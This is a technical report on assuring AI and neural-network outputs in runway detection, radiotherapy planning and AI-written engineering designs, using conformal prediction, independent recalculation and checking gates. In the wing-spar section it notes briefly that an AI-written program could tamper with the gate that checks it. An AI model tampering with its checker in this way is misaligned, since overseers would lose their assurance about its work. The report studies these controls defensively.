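Conformal prediction doesn't need a description of what a runway looks like. Engineers measure a trained network's errors on labelled images not used in its training, then enlarge its future outputs to allow for errors of that size.

Suppose they have 99 such calibration images, on which people have marked the runway. Each image gets a score for how wrong the network was, here the number of pixels by which the runway sticks out of the predicted box on the worst side. The engineers choose an error rate α, say 10%, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position

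k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and a 10% error rate, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 12 pixels, the system extends every future box by 12 pixels on each side. The extended box contains the whole runway whenever the new image's score is at most 12.

To find the chance of this, add the new image's unknown score to the 99 known ones. If the new image is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It is within the threshold if it is among the 90 lowest, and the chance of that is 90%. The general formula is

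1 − α ≤ P(the extended box contains the runway) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit requires that no two scores are equal. As Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, explain, the method assumes nothing about the network or how its errors are distributed. A poor network gets the same 90% as a good one, but with larger boxes.

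The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. Images drawn at random from one collection meet this condition, but successive frames from a single approach generally don't, and neither do calibration images from a few runways followed by a new image from somewhere else. Dario and colleagues found images of the same runway so similar that they kept all images of each runway together, in either the training set or the validation set.

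The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With one set of 99 images, the true coverage (the share of future runways that the extended boxes contain) typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 999 images, it differs by about 1 point.

Small error rates require large calibration sets. For an error rate of 1%, the threshold is the 99th and largest of the 99 scores. For 0.1%, it would be the 100th, which doesn't exist, so the box would have to be the entire image. An error rate of one in a billion would require at least 999,999,999 labelled images.

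### A test on runway images

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to two runway detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. They trained both on 11,546 synthetic images from the original LARD dataset and tested them on 2,315 images, some from real landings. They wanted boxes that contain the whole runway, because the position estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible.

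Under the usual scoring, which requires only that the box and the runway overlap enough, the detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3. The detectors had learned to draw tight boxes, which nearly always cut off part of the runway.

Zouzou and colleagues chose to allow at most a 30% chance of an error on one or more sides of the box. They set a separate threshold for each side, allowing a 7.5% chance of error on each. They enlarged the boxes either by a fixed number of pixels or in proportion to their size.

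| Detector and enlargement | Runways fully inside the box | Growth in side length | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 16% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 13% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 13% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 11% | 9.9 pixels |

All four versions did better than the guaranteed 70%, and the boxes grew only a little, but about a quarter of the runways still extended beyond their boxes. A lower error rate would require larger boxes, and a crop that is too large makes the corners harder to locate precisely. The guarantee also excludes runways that the detector missed, because the researchers could score only boxes that they could match to a runway. An operator would need a separate bound on how often the detector misses a runway.

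### When the conditions change

Coverage is an average over all conditions, so it can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose 95% of approaches are in clear weather, where the extended boxes contain the runway 94% of the time, and 5% are in fog, where they contain it only 14% of the time. The average is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 14 = 90%, so the system meets a 90% guarantee even though its boxes usually fail to contain the runway in fog. Engineers could calibrate separately for fog or night, but they would then need labelled images for each condition and a reliable way to recognise it in flight.

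If conditions change after calibration, even average coverage can fall below the guaranteed level. Chenni and colleagues measured this for a network that estimates the position and orientation of a spacecraft. They calibrated it on synthetic images and tested it on photographs of a physical model. With a target of 90%, actual coverage was 80.4% in diffuse light and 66.0% in harsh direct light. With a target of 80%, it was 31.2% and 10.6%, respectively.

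In some of these failures, no position of the spacecraft fitted the network's output, which served as a warning. In many others, the system returned a plausible range of positions that did not include the true one. At the 90% level, this happened on 8.0% of the photographs in diffuse light and 18.1% of those in direct light.

To fix this, Chenni and colleagues had another network redraw the synthetic calibration images in the style of the photographs. The spacecraft stays in the same place, so the labels remain correct. Coverage at the 90% level rose to between 92.4% and 93.6%, and plausible but wrong ranges fell to about 3% of the photographs. The ranges also became much wider. In the examples shown, the radius allowed around each point on the spacecraft grew from about 11 pixels to around 100.

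Like the TaxiNet proof, this result depends on a learned image generator, but the requirement is weaker because the redrawn images don't have to look exactly like photographs, as long as the network makes similar errors on both. If d is the difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the score distributions for the redrawn images and the photographs, coverage is at least 1 − α − d. Measuring d requires labelled photographs, which the method was meant to do without. The method also needs unlabelled photographs from the new conditions.

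Engineers can also weight the calibration scores. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes giving more weight to kinds of input that are more common in use than in calibration. If fog makes up 5% of the calibration images but half of this winter's approaches, each fog image counts 19 times as much as a clear one. This works if the weights are correct and the relation between image and answer hasn't changed. It can't help if the calibration set contains no fog. When conditions drift gradually, engineers can give recent scores more weight, which keeps coverage approximately right if the drift is limited.

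Adaptive conformal inference corrects itself during use. After each output, it adjusts the error rate that it will use next. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) sets out, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last box failed to contain the runway and 0 if it succeeded, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, a failure lowers the next error rate by 0.018, which makes the next box larger. A success raises it by 0.002.

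Over a long run, the share of failures approaches 10% for any sequence of images, so this method doesn't need exchangeability. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) also describes the guarantee as control of long-run coverage on arbitrary data. But the failures may all occur in one bank of fog. After six failures in a row, the method's adjusted error rate falls below zero and the box expands to the entire image, which doesn't help anyone find the runway. The method also needs the true answer after every output. A landing aircraft would have to get that from another instrument, so the camera would no longer be independent of the other instruments as intended.

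Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, first prove that a system is safe with a certain probability, provided that its perception errors stay within stated ranges. They then use recorded runs from a new environment to estimate the chance that those ranges still apply, so any weakening of the guarantee is explicit. So far they have tested this method on simple problems, such as a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The method needs runs for which the true positions are known.

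### Rejecting doubtful images

A runtime check can reject an output that looks unreliable. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the runway's corners and its uncertainty about each one. They warn that on unfamiliar images the network can predict low uncertainty for corners that are badly wrong. They therefore adapted a check from satellite navigation. It finds the aircraft position that best fits the predicted corners, then rejects the result if the corners are still too far from where they would appear from that position. This catches a misplaced corner, but if the network outlined a parallel runway of the same size, the check would probably accept it because all the corners would fit a single aircraft position.

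Dario and colleagues combined three checks on a small runway detector. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the operational design domain. The second checked the image for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges, and the third checked for unusual values inside the network. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, by a strict overlap standard. Together, the checks reduced undetected errors to 10.5%, but they also rejected correct detections on another 31.1% of the images.

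In heavy simulated fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images. The image check alone left only 1.2% undetected, but it did so by rejecting about 95% of all images. That rejection rate may be acceptable, since fog is outside this system's domain. With a moderate frosted blur, however, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images and the same check left 32.7% undetected. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such checks are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

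### How much testing a rare failure needs

In practice, assurance for a neural network often comes down to testing it on images held back from training, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is only 5%:

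(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A hundred trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that computes a certified range of positions from the image of a known target on a runway. The true position was in the range in all 100 synthetic tests. Those tests alone show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, so any stronger claim has to come from the method's proof.

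The trials must also be independent. Dario and colleagues' 2,212 test images show only 79 runways. If a detector had passed on every image, the rule would give a bound of 0.14%. But if failures depend on the runway, for example on faded markings, there are effectively only 79 trials and the bound is 3.8%. Synthetic images make it easy to increase n, but they may not resemble what the camera will see. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane, and it did well on those but poorly on images from four other sources.

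By the same rule, it would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the airliner target of one such failure per billion hours. That is three times as long as in Bloomfield and Rushby's estimate, which was based on only roughly even odds.

A wrong box in one image need not be catastrophic, because the system processes many images during an approach and the pilot or another instrument may notice the error. Designers can therefore allow the camera system a higher failure rate. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 10,000 landings would take about 30,000 landings without a failure, which is expensive but possible. The pilot or instrument checking the camera would then have to catch nearly all of its failures. But a single cause can disable both the camera and the check, as with the tank's two sensors. For example, fog can hide the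 runway from both the camera and the pilot.

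## Radiotherapy planning: checking every AI-made plan by a second route

Radiotherapy treats cancer by aiming beams of radiation at a tumour from many directions, so that the tumour receives a high dose and the surrounding organs less. A treatment plan specifies what the machine must do. AI systems can now produce complete plans, which hospitals check in the same kinds of ways as human-made ones. There is usually time for several checks before treatment, whereas a vision-based landing system has to answer within moments. The checks are less useful if they would miss the same errors as the planning system.

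### From a scan to machine settings

Planning starts with a CT scan, on which staff outline the target and nearby organs. They then add a margin around the target, because organs move and a patient never lies in quite the same position twice. The enlarged outline is the planning target volume (PTV). In the planning rules used in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), the margin around the prostate is 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm in every other direction. A doctor also prescribes a dose in gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, such as 60 gray.

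Planning software then searches for suitable machine settings. In volumetric modulated arc therapy (VMAT), the machine rotates around the patient while metal leaves move in and out of the beam to shape it. The software calculates the resulting dose throughout the body and compares it with a list of limits. Under Court and colleagues' rules, at least 98% of the prostate PTV must receive 57 gray or more. The hard constraint for the rectum is that at most 3% of it may receive 60 gray, and the goal is at most 1%.

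AI can do the outlining, the planning or both. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does both. One neural network outlines the target and organs on the CT scan. A second model, trained on existing plans, predicts what the dose should be at each point. An optimisation program then looks for machine settings that come as close as possible to the predicted dose, which is called dose mimicking. Conventional software, rather than AI, calculates the dose that those settings would deliver. The whole process took about 9 minutes, compared with 87 minutes for the hospital's usual one.

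### How often doctors accept the plans

In 2021, McIntosh and colleagues published a trial of AI-made plans for 100 prostate cancer patients in Toronto. According to Temerty Faculty of Medicine (2021), doctors considered 89% of the AI-made plans acceptable and preferred 72% of them to a human-made plan for the same patient. Planning took 47 hours instead of 118.

The 72% combines two phases of the trial. In the first, a simulation, doctors chose the AI-made plan 83% of the time. In the second, when their choice determined how real patients would be treated, the figure fell to 61%, as Hospital Healthcare reports. McIntosh and colleagues could not fully explain the fall. The plans had probably not got worse, since *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes the ones doctors turned down as quantitatively superior. Harms, in *Parallel/Opposed*,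 a debate published in 2026, notes that several trials have found a similar drop between testing and clinical use. Acceptance rates from simulations are therefore likely to be higher than those in clinical use.

Neugebauer and colleagues made both an AI plan and a conventional plan for each of 22 patients. Doctors judged the plans without knowing which was which, and rated 19 of the AI plans (86%) and 21 of the conventional plans (95%) acceptable. They preferred the conventional plan for 11 patients and the AI plan for four, rated the two plans equivalent for six, and rejected both for one. In the three unacceptable AI plans, the target outline overlapped an organ, which the planning model had not been adapted to handle. The comparison slightly favoured the conventional plans, because the staff who made them had MRI scans for 10 of the patients and the AI had only CT.

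Other recent studies report similar or higher rates. In *Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* (2026), doctors accepted 225 of 237 plans after a single automated run. Of the other 12, seven gave the target too high a dose, three broke organ limits and two needed small changes to the outlines. In *Evaluation of deep learning-based automated radiotherapy planning for early-stage lung cancer* (2025), two oncologists found all 16 automated plans acceptable, but disagreed in five cases on whether the automated or manual plan was better.

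Acceptance therefore partly reflects taste. It also doesn't show that a plan is free of errors, because a doctor who overlooks an error will accept the plan.

### The chain of checks

The software first compares the plan with the dose limits. A doctor then reviews the outlines and the dose, and a medical physicist reviews the whole plan.

Next, a separate program recalculates the dose from the machine settings and the scan. US guidance recommends such a check for every patient. *A pathway away from measurement-based patient-specific QA* (Barnes, 2025; QA means quality assurance) describes how these programs have developed from simple checks of how long the beam stays on into full three-dimensional dose calculations.

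Many hospitals also deliver the plan to a phantom, a dummy containing radiation detectors, before they treat the patient. The planning software predicts the dose the phantom should receive, and physicists compare this with the measured dose. Simply subtracting one dose from the other would be misleading at the edge of the target, where the dose falls so steeply that a harmless shift of 1 mm looks like a large error.

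The gamma test allows for small errors in both dose and position. For each measured point, a program looks at the calculated points around it. If a calculated point is r millimetres away and its dose differs by δ per cent, the program computes

Γ = √((r/2)² + (δ/3)²).

The smallest value of Γ over all the calculated points is γ, and the measured point passes if γ is at most 1. The 2 and 3 are the tolerances used here, 2 mm and 3%.

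Suppose a detector in the middle of the target, where the dose is nearly uniform, reads 2% less than planned. Nearby planned doses match no better, so γ is 2/3 and the point passes. With a difference of 4%, γ would be 4/3 and the point would fail. At the edge of the target, the dose might fall by 10 percentage points per millimetre. A reading that is 8 percentage points off would match the planned dose 0.8 mm away, so γ would be about 0.4 and the point would pass.

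*Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA* (Miften, Olch and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual tolerances for intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), which includes VMAT. At least 95% of the points that receive 10% or more of the dose should pass at 3% and 2 mm. If fewer than 90% pass, the hospital should not use the plan unless the failing points are clinically irrelevant.

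These tolerances can let important errors through. The 3% is normally a percentage of a single reference dose close to the maximum, not of the dose at each point. If part of the spinal cord should receive 40% of the reference dose, it could receive 7.5% more than planned and still pass. In addition, 5% of the points may fail by any amount, wherever they are. Miften and colleagues therefore advise physicists to look at where points fail and by how much, and to consider tighter tolerances for high-precision treatments.

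The last check is an external audit, which tests the hospital instead of an individual patient's plan. In the United States, the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC) sends hospitals a phantom shaped like part of the body. The hospital scans it, makes a plan, irradiates it and sends it back, and IROC measures the dose it received. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports 1,139 irradiations of a head-and-neck phantom between 2001 and 2011. Only 82% were within generous tolerances of 7% and 4 mm, although the pass rate rose from about 69% to 91%. For proton therapy between 2009 and 2024, *Trends and Challenges* (2026) reports pass rates ranging from 57% for a liver phantom to 97% for a brain phantom.

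### Whether recalculation and measurement find errors

Because an audit shows which hospitals delivered the wrong dose, researchers can use it to test the earlier checks. *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement* (2019) tested them with 339 results from the head-and-neck phantom. Recalculation flagged 12 times as large a share of the failures as the hospitals' own measurements did. In an earlier count of 337 results, 18 had failed. The hospitals' measurements had flagged one of the 18 (6%), while recalculation flagged 13 (72%) but also raised more false alarms. Eighteen failures are too few for precise percentages, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. Neither method was good at detecting modest errors.

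Other evidence also suggests that measurement misses many errors. Barnes describes an experiment in which 17 centres measured 12 versions of a plan for treating the spine, some with deliberate errors. Seven centres passed a total of 17 plans whose errors would have raised the dose to the spinal cord by more than 5%, and four passed six plans that would have raised it by more than 10%. Another team estimated that measurement would detect only 1.4% of the error scenarios it considered. *A six-year review of more than 13,000 patient-specific IMRT QA results* found that the gamma criteria used at one hospital detected hardly any errors in the plans, whereas measuring the dose at a single point was much more sensitive. According to the review, a hospital whose plans never fail may simply have an insensitive test.

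Barnes also cites two studies in which measurement did detect clinically relevant errors with suitable tolerances, so the method may be more effective than its use in hospitals has suggested. Recalculation has an advantage in these audits because many failures begin in the planning software. *Survey results of 3D-CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* reports calculation errors in 68% of failing phantoms and 17% of passing ones. However, recalculation would not reveal a machine whose leaves stop in the wrong place.

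In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff make a new plan each day while the patient lies on the treatment couch, so there is no time to measure it before treatment. As AI makes this kind of treatment more practical, hospitals will have to rely more on recalculation. Barnes concludes that hospitals may not need to measure every plan if they separately check the dose calculation, the machine and the transfer of data between them. In a recent UK survey, most centres measured only a small share of their plans.

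### When the check contains the same error

A second calculation is only partly independent if it uses the same data as the first. Both programs need data on the hospital's beam, which physicists measure in water. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* points out that the two programs generally use the same measurements, so an error in these can affect both. If the beam data lead both programs to underestimate the dose by 5%, they will agree on 60 gray while the patient receives about 63. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both a system and its check. The recalculation in the IROC study avoided this by using IROC's own reference beam data. A hospital that enters its own data into the same software may not get the same sensitivity.

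An error in the outline is even harder to catch, because every later step assumes the outline is correct. Court and colleagues deliberately made some plans with a margin of 3 mm instead of the required 4 to 6 mm. These plans met the target limits when checked against the PTV used for planning, with 98% of the prostate PTV receiving a median of 59.0 gray. When they were checked against the PTV with the correct margin, the median was 56.2 gray, below the limit of 57 gray.

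Neugebauer and colleagues' results show how this could happen with AI outlines. The AI's targets had a median volume of 54.2 cubic centimetres, compared with 68.3 for the conventional ones. Doctors rated target coverage as good in all 22 AI plans, and every plan they selected passed the later quality checks. The smaller outlines may have been correct, but good coverage of an outline would not have revealed an error in the outline itself.

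The table shows which checks could reveal four kinds of error, provided that the error is large enough.

| Error | Dose limits | Recalculation, same beam data | Recalculation, separate beam data | Phantom measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the planning software's dose calculation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong beam data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan altered on its way to the machine | No | No | No | Yes |
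| Target outline or margin too small | No | No | No | No |

Even programs that share no data can fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

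If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It happened 1,255 times. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and one from California on 936. The expected number of shared failures was

1,000,000 × 0.000323 × 0.000936 ≈ 0.3,

but the Californian program failed on all 323 of the inputs that defeated the Virginian one. A user who ran the second program to check the first would never have had a correct answer to compare with a wrong one.

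The programmers had found the same things difficult. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, although different angles can have cosines that round to the same number. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, with the angle at the chosen point either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that a second program may add less reliability than multiplying the failure rates suggests. The same could be true of two dose calculations from different companies if both sets of programmers struggled with the same piece of physics.

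In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs were in three languages, and the agents used models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

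Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the original average, and two sound programs can outvote it. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### Whether reviewers notice

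The automatic checks take the outline and margin as given, so finding errors in those inputs is mostly up to people. Court and colleagues gave five physicists 20 automated prostate plans to review. The researchers had entered a wrong prescription, a wrong margin or both in five of the plans, so the errors were in the user's input rather than the AI's own work.

The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. Margins were much harder to check. Two physicists did not comment on them and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged most of the correct margins, clearing only 2, 5 and 10 of the 16 plans without a margin error. The physicist who cleared only 2 flagged 18 of the 20 plans, which does little to show which ones are wrong. Years of experience made no apparent difference, though the test was small and all five physicists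 came from one institution.

One reason is that a prescription is a single number, whereas a margin surrounds a curved object in three dimensions. Two physicists measured the margin by hand on the screen. A third recreated the enlarged outline in different software, which expands shapes slightly differently, so even correct margins seemed wrong.

Court and colleagues tried two changes to the display. For half of the plans, they added the words "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of the PTV. The labels made no difference, possibly because the physicists did not expect that information there. The researchers then added a reference outline with a 5 mm margin to the other plans and asked for a second review. The physicists still flagged too many correct plans. One who had ignored margins began to flag them, but only after learning that margins were an issue.

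Doctors who correct AI outlines may also stay too close to them. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (2026), Guberina, Khouya and colleagues found that in bladder cancer, the accuracy of the corrected outlines depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's originals. They attribute this to automation bias, although some of the dependence could arise because the same patients are difficult for both doctors and AI.

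*Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025) found that doctors agreed more with one another, and with their own earlier work, when they started from an AI outline. This consistency is useful if the AI is right, but doctors who start from the same wrong outline may also agree, so a second doctor's approval is weaker evidence than it appears. Experience probably offers some protection. In the mammogram study reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, less than half the share among very experienced readers.

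Court and colleagues expect training and warnings in the user guide to help less than changes to the system. They are adding default margins for each hospital, so that users rarely have to type one, and an alert when someone changes the default. They also suggest checklists and software that checks the margin automatically, but they have not yet tested how well any of these measures work. Neugebauer and colleagues propose that doctors approve the outlines before they look at the dose, which would at least stop a good-looking dose from distracting them.

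Software can verify a margin because the planning rules specify it in millimetres, but no such rule defines where a tumour ends. A doctor could check the AI's outline of the target by drawing one without seeing it and then comparing the two. However, at Neugebauer and colleagues' hospital, outlining the target and reviewing the organs took doctors an average of 37 minutes per patient, a large part of the time that automation was meant to save.

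## AI-written engineering designs: admitting only what a separate program accepts

Language models can now write the program that draws an aircraft part, the schedule for a hospital's operating theatres, or the code that runs a factory valve. Engineers can often state exactly what requirements such a design must meet, whereas no rule defines where a tumour ends. A separate program can test each design against those requirements and reject any that fail. If the test is right, nobody has to trust the language model that produced the design.

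The arrangement is useful when a design is hard to produce but easy to check. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that has to fit 36 operations into 12 theatre sessions. There are 12^36 ways to assign them, or about 7 × 10^38, not counting the choice of order and starting times. The hospital has only one robotic scope, but a program can confirm that a finished schedule never needs it in two rooms at once by comparing at most 630 pairs of operations.

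### A wing spar drawn by a language model

Tan (2026) tried this in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* on a wing spar, the main beam that runs along a wing. Claude Opus 5.5 had to write a program that draws a tapered aluminium segment of the spar, 2.4 m long, with four holes to save weight and three stiffeners.

Before the model started, Tan approved a formal version of the geometric requirement with 17 clauses. One requires exactly six flat faces. Another gives the position of each hole and a radius of 60 mm, with a tolerance of 0.001 mm. The model received a fixed prompt but could not see the checker or an existing reference program for the same part.

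The checker, which Tan calls a gate, runs the model's program for at most 120 seconds and monitors it for forbidden actions such as using the network. The program must produce exactly one geometry file, in metres. The gate then opens that file in a fresh process, runs 23 checks on the shape, and rejects the design if any check fails.

Tan tried the gate on 32 test cases beforehand. Fifteen were altered versions of the reference design, for example with one hole 1 mm out of place or a stiffener missing, and the gate rejected them all. In one of these, a hole was in the wrong place but the program printed the correct overall dimensions. The gate caught the error because it measures the shape itself and does not rely on the program's output.

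The model took 40 seconds to write its program, which passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed, the model would have had two more attempts, with a list of the clauses it had broken. If those had also failed, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same checks. One success is very little evidence of how often the model would succeed on other parts, but the guarantee doesn't depend on its success rate.

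### What acceptance establishes

The guarantee is that, for every valid input and every proposed design,

if the gate admits the design, the design satisfies the formal specification.

Tan sets out the conditions for it:

- Someone with authority has approved the formal specification, including which part of the requirement it covers.
- A deterministic checker tests designs against that specification and finishes in the time available.
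- No design gets through unless the checker accepts it.
- The checker is sound, so it never accepts a design that breaks the specification.
- The inputs meet their stated assumptions, for example about units.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the language model's reliability. A poor model would have more designs rejected, which wastes time but lets no bad designs through. The checker doesn't have to accept every good design either, since rejecting one only sends the work to the fallback.

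In the wing-spar study, tests and Tan's own review of the code support the claim that the checker is sound, but there is no proof. The third condition is also weaker than it looks, because the gate has to run a program that a language model wrote, and Tan did not show that the operating system isolates this program from everything else. A program that tampered with the gate could get a bad design admitted. An ordinary drawing program is unlikely to do this, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for any program the model might write.

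The gate also covers only a small part of the work. Tan divided the analysis into 17 units, and the AI-written drawing was the only one that a gate admitted. Conventional software did six without AI, including the stress calculation. Having an AI propose whether the stress was within its limit would have gained nothing, because the checker would have had to do the whole comparison anyway. In four units Tan accepted or rejected material that AI had helped to produce. In the other six Tan made the judgement with AI advice, including whether the loads were realistic and whether the simplified model was adequate. Nobody independent reviewed these decisions.

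### When the specification missed a region

The stress criteria show how an approved specification can still be incomplete. The software calculates stress by dividing the part into a mesh of thousands of small elements. If a finer mesh gives a very different answer, the result is unreliable. Tan's rule therefore required the stress to be below its limit and to change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes.

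Tan had expected an unreliable stress peak where the beam is clamped, so the rule excluded that region of the flange, the horizontal part of the beam. In the rest of the flange, the highest stress on the finer mesh was 246.5 megapascals, about half of the 469 at which the metal yields. But on the medium mesh it was 182.6, which is 25.9% lower. The evaluation program therefore returned "not converged" instead of a pass, and the question went to a human.

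This peak was at the loaded end, opposite the clamp, and the rule did not mention that end. In a later check, stress in the middle of the flange changed by only about 0.2%, so the problem is probably confined to the ends. Tan left the verdict as it was, because changing the rule after seeing the result would have defeated the purpose of setting it in advance. The omission only caused an unnecessary referral in this case, but an omission elsewhere could just as easily let a bad design pass.

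### A rules engine with a veto

*GURU*, from the company MSBAI, applies the same principle to a whole system of AI agents. Language models translate what the user wants into structured records with explicit units and limits. Smaller trained models propose and rank actions. Before an important action takes effect, a rules engine tests it against hard limits, using a constraint solver where several limits interact. If the action breaks a limit, the engine blocks it, switches to a fallback or refers it to a person, depending on how serious the violation is.

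The main evidence for the rules engine comes from fluid dynamics. Software that simulates airflow around an aircraft first fills the space with a mesh, which has to be very fine next to the skin, where the air slows down. In a test on 312 aircraft surfaces, the full system made the mesh fine enough across 98% of the surface. Without the symbolic rules, that fell to 85%. Removing either of two learned components caused a larger drop, 23 percentage points for one and 18 for the other.

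This result comes from earlier published work with an older mesh generator, and MSBAI has not repeated it on the current system. It measures how much the rules improve the meshes, not whether they stop every forbidden action.

With the current system, 74 of 100 simulations of aircraft shapes new to it reached a stable solution at the first attempt, compared with 0.75% for the older system. A new mesh generator with randomly chosen settings had already raised the rate to 39%, and learned settings raised it to 74%. The flow solver still determines whether a simulation has succeeded. In one case, a trained model predicted a 90% chance of success for a simulation that then failed.

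MSBAI describes six applications, at very different stages.

| Application | What has the final say | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid dynamics | Flow solver and mesh checks | Measured |
| Satellite tracking | Orbital calculations | Measured, but two of five screening stages are unfinished |
| Operating visualisation software | Whether the requested result appears | Measured on a small development benchmark |
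| Routing aircraft around falling debris | NASA's conflict-alerting software | Prototype, using a replayed event and invented encounters |
| Teams of drones | Rules about permitted tactics | Simulation only |
| Small nuclear reactor | Physics model with a veto | Veto designed but not built |

The drone simulations show that collisions can increase when keeping drones apart is a goal rather than a hard limit. The rules engine decides which tactics are legal, but the controller weighs the distance between drones against other goals. After further training, missions succeeded in 70% of simulations, up from 56%, but collisions occurred in 3.9%, up from 2.1%. *GURU* identifies a hard, independently checked limit on separation as the next step.

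### When the AI also writes the check

In the operating-theatre example, a language model wrote a program to produce the schedule and then a check for it. Both left out the rule that the rooms share one robotic scope, so the schedule passed the check even though it needed the scope in two places at once. This is a common-cause failure, as when two dose calculations use the same wrong beam data.

Ma and colleagues built VERAS to make such omissions easier to find. Checking programs test the finished plan against constraints taken from the original task description. Each checker records which constraints it covers, so "no violations found" applies only to those. If the record is incomplete and there is time left, a second AI agent with no access to the earlier conversation looks for violations the checkers would miss. The first agent then revises its program. VERAS keeps the revision only if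 the output is still valid and does no worse on the constraints the system can check.

VERAS passed 46 of the 107 planning and scheduling tasks in a benchmark, compared with a published result of 38 for OpenAI's Codex agent using the same language model. To pass, a plan had to satisfy the benchmark's separate evaluator and be reasonably close to the best known solution. The advantage may be smaller on new tasks, because the researchers looked at failures on this benchmark while developing the system.

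The system called in the second agent on 103 of the 107 tasks. It does this only when coverage is incomplete, so the checkers must have left something out on nearly every task. The second agent seems to help a great deal. On six hard tasks, the full system passed five and a version without the second agent passed none, though six tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely. A language model that looks for missing constraints can still miss some, so its search adds evidence but doesn't make the check complete.

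VERAS also planned investments for a 54-bus distribution network. Its plan cost $39.4 million a year, compared with $42.1 million for the better of two expert-designed models, and passed a separate audit of the constraints. The researchers selected this run separately, so the saving may not be typical. They advise users to apply domain-specific checks to any program VERAS generates before using it.

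### Code for industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller is a small computer that runs a machine or part of a plant. It reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs many times a minute, in a cycle called a scan. Language models can write these programs, and a model checker can check them by exploring every state the program can reach within a mathematical model of it. The checker either proves that a property holds or finds a sequence of inputs that violates it.

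*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model checker to judge programs written by seven language models for 117 tasks. Its system lets the language model compile, run and repair its program before submitting it. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran each program alongside a reference program and compared their outputs after every scan, instead of using a model checker.

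| | Tu and colleagues | Chen, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 117 | 301 |
| Programs that compiled | 99.2% | 84.0% |
| Programs that met the specification | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| What counted as meeting it | Model checker proved at least 80% of the properties | Same outputs as the reference after every scan |
| Where the specification came from | An earlier benchmark, corrected by engineers | Existing programs, with written requirements partly drafted by AI and reviewed by two engineers |

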